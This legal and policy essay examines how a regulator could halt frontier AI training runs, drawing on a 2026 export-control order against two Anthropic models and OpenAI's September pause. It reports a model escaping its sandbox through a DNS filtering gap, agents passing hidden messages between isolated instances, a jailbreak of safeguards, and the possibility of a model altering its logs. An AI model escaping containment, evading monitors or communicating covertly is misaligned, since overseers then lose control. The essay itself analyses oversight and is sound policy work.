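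A training halt forbids a company to use its own chips and data, under threat of penalties. The export-control letter that cut off two AI models in June 2026 also limited what a company could do with its own products. A developer facing a halt does not have to prove damage to its reputation, because it can point to its property and contracts. This gives it a stronger claim to notice than Anthropic had, and makes *Ralls* the better comparison. But a week-long halt might cost a developer far less than the billions of dollars that Anthropic estimated it would lose in 2026 alone from the government's actions.

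The difference can also help the regulator. A customer that distrusts a product can protect itself by switching it off, and seldom needs to punish the supplier before hearing from it. A regulator worried about a training run cannot switch it off itself, so if the developer will not stop voluntarily, an order may be the only way to protect the public. The emergency exception applies if serious harm could occur during the notice period. A regulator with evidence that a model was already trying to copy itself out of the data centre would have a better reason to act before giving notice than Hegseth had.

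The regulator should expect less deference than the D.C. Circuit gave the military. The judges were reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of its own equipment during a conflict, and a civilian agency that stops a private company's work cannot rely on that reluctance to the same extent. In *Ralls*, the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence even though the order came from the president. If the danger leaves time for a telephone call and a written reply by the next morning, the agency should allow both. Otherwise, it should send the unclassified evidence as soon as the run has stopped. Anthropic waited 15 days for the evidence behind its exclusion, and a developer would be paying for idle chips throughout a similar wait.

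## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Ordinary customers lost access to products because of this order, whereas the supply-chain designations concerned government and military business.

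### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to find and fix security flaws in software. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June.

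Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next day. An administration official said the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said a 1 p.m. Eastern phone call gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the deadline for obeying the letter, but by the company source's account, that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

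Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement would apply "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

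Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. He also reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

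### Two accounts of the jailbreak

On 13 June, David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and that a bypass that could operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

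Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much smaller. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could also reproduce the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed that report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

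Anthropic eventually trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is consistent with both accounts, because Sacks could say the company had been able to fix the problem all along, and Anthropic could say it blocked some harmless work to end a dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to a different part of the department.

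### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and it does not publish them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. When such a letter halts a company's existing business, it works as a summary stop order.

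Lutnick cited two sources of authority, and neither fits the order well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign national, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, although the law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding a risk.

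His other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act gives informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control, which helps the government. But the power covers only technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may be enough for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not explain how Fable became an identified technology under the Act.

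The larger doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer uses its model. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign engineer who can open the model weights file probably receives technology in this sense. But a customer only types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on a server.

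Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS said in 2016 that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

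The government's best reply is that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this argument is plausible. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which brings back the dispute over the jailbreak.

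None of these theories covers training itself. A training run inside a US data centre transfers nothing to a foreign person if only Americans work on it. A letter that barred foreign engineers from accessing the weights could still slow a run badly, and Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude researchers needed to fix a safety problem.

### How the Act limits review

Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 4821, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts them from the APA's rules on rulemaking, hearings and licences, and from its whole chapter on judicial review. Anthropic therefore had no right under section 558(c) to a warning and a chance to comply. It also could not have asked a judge to set aside the letter as arbitrary and capricious, the argument that defeated the offshore wind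 orders. Lutnick's failure to give reasons would probably have invalidated the letter under the APA, but it mattered much less here.

A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers). A Chinese textile maker tried this in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), after the Commerce Department put it on a list of restricted foreign companies for alleged forced labour. The district court refused an injunction and the D.C. Circuit affirmed. The Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). To win, a challenger must show that the agency violated a clear and mandatory limit on its power. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough, so a judge could think Lutnick's reading of "export" wrong and still leave his letter in force.

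Courts can also still hear constitutional claims, because Section 4821 does not mention them and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar them. That case concerned a dismissed CIA employee, so the rule applies even where national security is at stake. Anthropic could have brought a due process claim in a federal district court and asked for a preliminary injunction. It might also have raised a free speech claim. But *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, calls court challenges to export controls "relative long shots" because judges defer so much on national security.

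Disobeying the letter to force a hearing would have been reckless. The Act requires a hearing before the department imposes a civil fine, but a person who wilfully breaks the export rules can also face up to 20 years in prison. A company in that position has an argument under *Ex parte Young*, but relying on it would be risky for its executives.

### What Anthropic lost and whether anyone heard it

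Anthropic kept the weights of both models and was formally still allowed to serve US citizens and permanent residents, but it lost the use of both products and the income from them because it could not check users' nationality in time. A judge would probably consider that practical effect, particularly since officials could have learned of the difficulty by asking.

The government could answer that nobody has a right to trade abroad. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), customs officials rejected a shipment of tea as substandard and later destroyed it. The Supreme Court held that the importer had no vested right to trade with foreign nations and no right to a judicial hearing on the tea's quality. This argument is strong for overseas customers but much weaker for a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco or for the American customers who also lost access.

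Whether Anthropic had a prior hearing depends on whose account of Friday is right. If officials spent hours discussing the jailbreak with Anthropic and asking it to act, they came close to the modest hearing that *Loudermill* requires. If they telephoned with a 90-minute ultimatum and no details, they did not. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Either account leaves a further problem, because the conversations concerned a jailbreak but the letter was based on a risk from foreign military intelligence. Nobody is known to have asked Anthropic about that risk before the letter arrived.

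The government had a stronger claim of urgency than it would have had for a model still months from completion, because Fable was already in public use and any danger was immediate. By Sacks's account, a day's delay would have left a cyberweapon available to anyone who knew the jailbreak, while Anthropic's account implied that the delay would have exposed the public to nothing that rival models did not already offer. But warning Anthropic could hardly have increased the danger, because Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. The government also had time between the phone call and the letter to send Anthropic the report from Amazon and ask for a written reply.

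No formal hearing followed. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the regulations give agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. It could also appeal to Kessler, the head of the office that had issued the letter, but the letter would stay in force during the appeal unless he agreed to suspend it. Neither route guaranteed a prompt decision by someone outside the department.

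The restrictions lasted 18 days, far less than the 90 days the Supreme Court allowed in *Mallen*. But Mallen was guaranteed a hearing. Anthropic's position was closer to the horse trainer's in *Barchi*, whose suspension could end before the state had to justify it.

Talks are a poor substitute for a hearing because the official can ask for more than a solution to the original problem. A hearing officer would have decided only whether the facts justified the letter, whereas Anthropic's commitments on 30 June included early government access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

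### Was the letter valid?

A lawyer defending the letter would say as little as possible about the meaning of "export", because the government did not have to prove that its reading was right, only that it broke no clear limit. Congress had authorised this kind of notice, a trusted company had reported a current threat, and officials had asked Anthropic to deal with it before they issued a formal order. They also eased the restrictions within two weeks and removed them within three. On these facts a judge might well hold that the government could act before a hearing, and might be reluctant to question its assessment of a hacking tool.

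The best argument against the letter may be that it reached too far. Judges could disagree in good faith about whether using a model is an export, but section 744.22 applies to military-intelligence users connected with particular countries, and Lutnick made no finding that a British hospital or a Canadian law firm posed that risk. The letter's reach therefore comes closer than the export question to the breach of a clear limit that an *ultra vires* claim requires. The government would reply that it could not tell real customers from intermediaries for foreign spies, but a judge would expect some evidence of that.

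The due process case gets stronger after the first evening, because officials no longer had to hurry once the models were offline. Under *Al Haramain*, they should then have promptly given Anthropic their reasons and unclassified evidence.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, as calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If a court agreed with him, it could uphold the letter as a control on the models' weights, and Anthropic would never have needed to cut off its customers. Few companies would rely on that reading while the government was threatening to prosecute them.

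### The customer that sued

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and a separate statute on emergency economic powers. It asked the judge to cancel the directive. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that the company also wanted its access restored during the case, to save its business from destruction.

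A customer has a weak claim that it was entitled to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped funding the home, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. Legion could try to distinguish that case by pointing out that the letter directly barred its Canadian staff from using the model.

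Lutnick withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued. No court is reported to have ruled on the letter, and no outcome has been reported in Legion's case. The withdrawal would not automatically have ended the lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and told the court that, based on the information it then had, it did not expect to put him back. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not repeat the conduct he challenged. Lutnick had expressly kept open the option of doing so again, and in July Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal".

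## Could a training halt also be attacked as censorship or a taking?

Anthropic never challenged the June letter in court, but a developer whose training run is halted would probably sue over more than the missing hearing. It could argue that the halt restrains speech in advance, which the First Amendment rarely allows, and that it takes property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. The speech claim is the greater risk for a regulator, because a court that accepted it would demand much quicker review than due process requires.

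### The safeguards in Freedman v. Maryland

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days after a judge first halted publication. Justice Stewart would have blocked publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A regulator who thought a training run had a one in a hundred chance of causing mass deaths could not meet that test.

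Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes with good procedures. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have licensed the film, but prosecuted him anyway. Justice Brennan reversed the conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

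- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

In Maryland the exhibitor had to sue, and the film stayed off the screen in the meantime. In one earlier case, the first ruling had taken four months and the final victory had taken six. Brennan pointed to a better model, a New York law on obscene books that required a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing. He did not make those deadlines mandatory. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the Court struck down Chicago's film ordinance, which did not assure a prompt judicial decision.

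These rules are stricter than ordinary due process in several ways.

| | Ordinary due process | *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes to court | Usually the target | The agency |
| Who must persuade the judge | Often the target, if it wants the order blocked | The agency |
| How long the restraint may last before a ruling | Up to 90 days in *Mallen* | The shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision |
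| Who makes the final decision | Often the agency, subject to review | A court |

The justices also trusted the censors less than they trusted other officials. Maryland's highest court had overturned the film board in every reported case, and Brennan took this as a sign that censors undervalue free expression. In *Hodel*, by contrast, the Court took the reversal of three mine closures as evidence that review worked.

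The second safeguard, that a restraint preserve the status quo, is hard to apply to a training run. Halting a run that began last month changes the status quo, unlike keeping an unreleased film off the screen. The regulator's best answer is that the checkpoint preserves everything the developer had when the order arrived.

### Is code speech?

*Freedman* applies only if a halt restrains speech, so the developer needs an argument of roughly this kind:

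1. Computer code is speech, and a training run is code in use.
2. A trained model produces speech, so training it creates a tool for speaking.
3. An order to stop training therefore restrains speech before it happens.

The best-known case on whether code is speech is the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the program, a paper about it, or even his instructions in English. The appeals court held by two votes to one that the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, was expression protected by the First Amendment because cryptographers used it to explain their ideas to each other. The majority rejected the government's argument that code loses this protection because it can also control a computer.

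She then applied *Freedman* to the export rules, which the Commerce Department had taken over by then. The rules set a 90-day limit for licence decisions, but the limit stopped applying once officials referred an application to the president. The rules also set no firm deadline for internal appeals and allowed no judicial review. Much of this resembles the procedure Anthropic faced in June 2026, so the company could have used her reasoning.

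The decision is not precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case before more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be expressive, but they also let the government regulate what code does.

Judge Nelson objected in his *Bernstein* dissent that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. A regulator does not need that argument to defend a training halt, because Bernstein wanted to publish his program, whereas a halt only stops chips from running one. The developer could still publish its training code, teach it and argue about it.

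Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw a similar line, although they favour strong AI regulation. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights with object code, the version of a program translated for a computer to run, and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection, although Fletcher left that question open. Their comparison is still persuasive, because people don't read weights to learn what someone else thinks.

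A developer might answer that it expresses its values through how it trains a model. Elon Musk's company xAI has made a similar claim against Colorado's AI law, alleging that the law forces it to change the training and outputs of its chatbot Grok, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. This argument fits a law about a model's views better than it fits an order to stop a dangerous experiment.

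### Are a model's answers speech?

No court has settled this question. The most discussed ruling came in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google over her son's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* quotes Judge Anne Conway saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive that output. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free speech organisation FIRE, warns that without protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

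The parties settled before an appeals court could decide. As of July 2026, courts had given no definitive guidance, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the victim's widow was contesting that defence in October (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

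Developers have come closest to a victory in the Eighth Circuit. Minnesota banned AI tools that let users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, and xAI sued five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the district judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, and did not discuss whether its speech claim was likely to succeed. On 2 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit blocked the law while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). A free speech claim can therefore stop an AI law quickly, but this order doesn't show what the judges think of AI output.

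A California judge also sided with regulators in August, refusing to block a law on personalised social media feeds for minors. The judge treated the feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as an amplified form of their own speech, without giving the model any rights. That seems the most likely outcome, but it helps a developer less during training, because nobody is using the unfinished model to speak yet and customers can still use the developer's existing models. The developer could reply that a halt is a prior restraint, like stopping a printing press before it prints.

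In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because the tax singled out the press. But in *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it gave a building permit requirement as an example of a general law that newspapers cannot attack as a licensing scheme for speech, even if a newspaper needs a permit for a printing plant. A statute that covers only AI training looks more like the tax, though it singles out a risky process rather than a group of publishers.

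### When the danger is physical

Even if a model's outputs are speech, a regulator can argue that it is stopping dangerous conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials sought to close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not call for First Amendment review, because the illegal activity had nothing to do with books. The owners could also sell the same books elsewhere. A developer would argue that its case differs because it cannot continue a halted training run elsewhere.

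The regulator's reasons therefore matter. If it halts a run because the model has been trying to break out of the data centre, the order resembles the bookshop closure. If it acts because the model can write clear instructions for making a pathogen, the danger comes from what a reader could learn from the text, and a judge might treat the order as a restriction on content. Such a restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher take this possibility seriously, but they think a regulator could meet that test for biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training and advice to designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

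They argue that requiring approval before a developer publishes weights or offers a model to customers would be a licensing scheme. It could be upheld if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and the burden of proof on the government. They warn that an outright ban on development would be closer to the restraint in the Pentagon Papers case. A temporary halt to one training run falls between the two.

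A court will probably treat a halt based on physical danger as a regulation of conduct, particularly if the developer remains free to publish its research. The regulator would then have to satisfy *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, and *Freedman* would not apply. Under *O'Brien*, a rule about conduct may incidentally limit expression if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to. This reasoning does not protect an official who halts a run to punish a developer's public criticism, which is close to what Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

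### Would the government have to pay?

A developer could also argue that a halt takes its property by denying it the use of its chips and weights. xAI has already made a takings argument against a California law that requires disclosures about training data, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The claim against a temporary halt is weaker because a halt usually leaves the property intact, while disclosure can permanently destroy a trade secret.

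In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a regional agency stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners wanted automatic compensation for those months. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. A court must weigh the economic effect on the property as a whole, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A 30-day halt to one training run would rarely justify payment under that test. But Justice Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

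A wartime case is closer on its facts. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. By contrast, the government had to compensate the owner of a coal mine that it seized and operated in 1943 to avert a strike (*United States v. Pewee Coal*, 1951). An AI regulator could similarly owe compensation if it took over a developer's chips for its own tests. It might also owe compensation if it ordered the developer to erase a model's weights, gave the weights to a rival or left a halt in place indefinitely.

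Winning compensation on a takings claim would not restart the training run. The Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays, so courts generally will not block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation. The claim could also hurt the developer's request for an injunction, because the government would argue that money can repair the harm.

### What a careful regulator would change

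The speech claim is a reason to add procedural safeguards to a stop order, even though it will probably fail against a halt based on physical danger. No appeals court has settled whether a model's outputs are speech, and a regulator that wrongly assumed they are not could have an otherwise sound order struck down over procedure. It can reduce that risk by going to court itself within a few days, accepting the burden of proof, and letting the order lapse on a fixed date unless a judge extends it. The regulator could still halt training within hours, since *Freedman* permits a brief restraint before a judge rules. The main drawback is that it must have its evidence ready for a judge almost immediately.

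The order should also describe the physical danger and leave the developer free to publish and discuss its work. If the danger is the text itself, such as pathogen instructions, the regulator should assume that *Freedman* applies.

The takings claim affects a regulator's plans much less than the censorship claim does. A regulator that leaves the chips and checkpoints with the developer and sets an end date for the halt has little reason to budget for compensation.

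## What facts would justify halting a training run before a hearing?

A regulator has the strongest case for halting a training run before a hearing when it has reliable evidence that the model is already doing something dangerous. If the danger is only forecast, even by a good forecast, there is usually time to hear the developer first. No court is known to have applied the Mathews test to a training run, but OpenAI's halt of its own runs in September 2026 gives some idea of how fast a developer can stop and what it loses by stopping.

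### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, during training on a search task, an OpenAI model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

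OpenAI stopped only that run at first. Later it also paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, because it had assumed in its safety argument that these models could not reach the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October.

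The company now has a central switch for such cases. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the switch breaks down. The switch works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a stop command. It should be enough to stop reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Earlier training on stored text needs no output from the model, so a regulator should ask whether the developer has a separate way to stop that training.

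A halt within hours is therefore technically easy for at least one large developer. Most of the delay in September came after a person knew about the problem.

### What a halt costs the developer

The private interest in the Mathews test includes the cost of leaving chips idle. If a run uses 100,000 chips that each cost the developer $2 an hour, idling them all costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. The cost falls to $1.44 million a day if the developer can move 70 per cent of the chips to other work, such as serving customers.

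| Length of halt | All chips idle | 70 per cent moved to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4.8 million | $1.44 million |
| 11 days, as in OpenAI's pause | $52.8 million | $15.8 million |
| 90 days, the maximum in *Mallen* | $432 million | $129.6 million |

An order that stops only one run, rather than the whole data centre, could therefore save the developer more than two-thirds of the idle cost.

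Without a checkpoint of the weights, a halt on the sixtieth day would waste $288 million of computing. If the developer saves one every four hours, an abrupt halt destroys at most $800,000 of work. A checkpoint is worth less if the developer no longer trusts the model. OpenAI decided not to resume the model that escaped in September and planned a fresh run instead, but the model's behaviour caused that loss, and a government order would not have added to it.

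The cost of lost time is harder to estimate. If the finished model would earn $10 million a day more than the model it replaces, a ten-day delay could cost $100 million on top of the cost of the idle chips, and more if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. Resuming from a checkpoint would not recover that money. A judge would want evidence of the loss, such as sales forecasts that the developer wrote before the dispute.

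OpenAI's experience supports both sides. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause was the company's second in three months, so a developer would struggle to argue that a week's halt must ruin it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explained an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning, said that the company's new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the later pause hurt its competitive position. A voluntary pause is an imperfect guide to the effects of a stop order, because the company could choose when to end the pause and which work to restart first.

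A halt of a few days causes a serious loss, but it is unlikely to threaten a company that can spend $4.8 million a day on one run. After two months, the idle chips alone could cost $288 million, and by then a court should expect much better evidence from the regulator.

### How often would an alarm be false?

An alert from a monitoring system is weak evidence by itself because real escapes are rare. If a monitor checks a million tasks a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will raise ten false alarms a day. If a real escape happens once in a hundred days, about one alert in a thousand points to a real escape.

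If someone compares each alert with the network records, and this check rules out 999 of every 1,000 false alarms without dismissing any real ones, about half of the remaining alerts will be real. That could satisfy a standard as low as the NRC's "adequate evidence." A ten-minute check of the network records may therefore be the most valuable additional safeguard under the Mathews test, and it delays the order very little.

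OpenAI has a similar rule for itself. When its monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A regulator could call during that half hour and ask what they have found. This would give the developer a very short prior hearing, in which an engineer might explain that the "outside" server was part of the test.

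### What could take the place of an indictment?

An AI regulator will have no indictment like the one in *Mallen*, so it has to look for similar reassurance in other evidence.

**An inspector's written finding** is the quickest evidence to get. It is not independent, because the inspector works for the regulator, but the Court accepted the word of the state's testing official in *Barchi*. The finding is most reliable on things the inspector can see, such as whether the run is still going or a cable is still connected. A judge should trust it less as a prediction of what the model might learn to do next month.

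A logged incident is good evidence of what the model did because the developer's own equipment records it, usually before anyone has a reason to argue about it. But a model capable of escaping might also be able to change the log. In July, OpenAI models had written files to an internal software store and used them to pass messages between agents that should have been isolated from each other, 日本時事新聞 reports. An inspector should therefore rely on records that the model cannot write to.

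A log is easier to interpret when the developer has already written down what must never happen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If such a document assumes that the model cannot reach the internet, one confirmed connection disproves the assumption, and a judge can understand why that matters without technical training.

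An independent evaluator's report comes closest to the grand jury's role, at least in principle. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

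OpenAI followed in November with pilots for four outside organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ considerably in what a regulator could learn from them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is useful but unlikely to produce a witness to a live training run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good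 Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of that promise.

Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) itself lists independence as something evaluators need, including holding no equity in the company they assess.

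These criticisms matter most when an evaluator declares a model safe. An evaluator with friends at the company has good reason to double-check before reporting that its model is dangerous, so a judge could give such a warning considerable weight. Timing is the more practical difficulty. In an emergency, a regulator needs an evaluator who can see the records and is free to contact it immediately, so a right to publish a report months later does not help.

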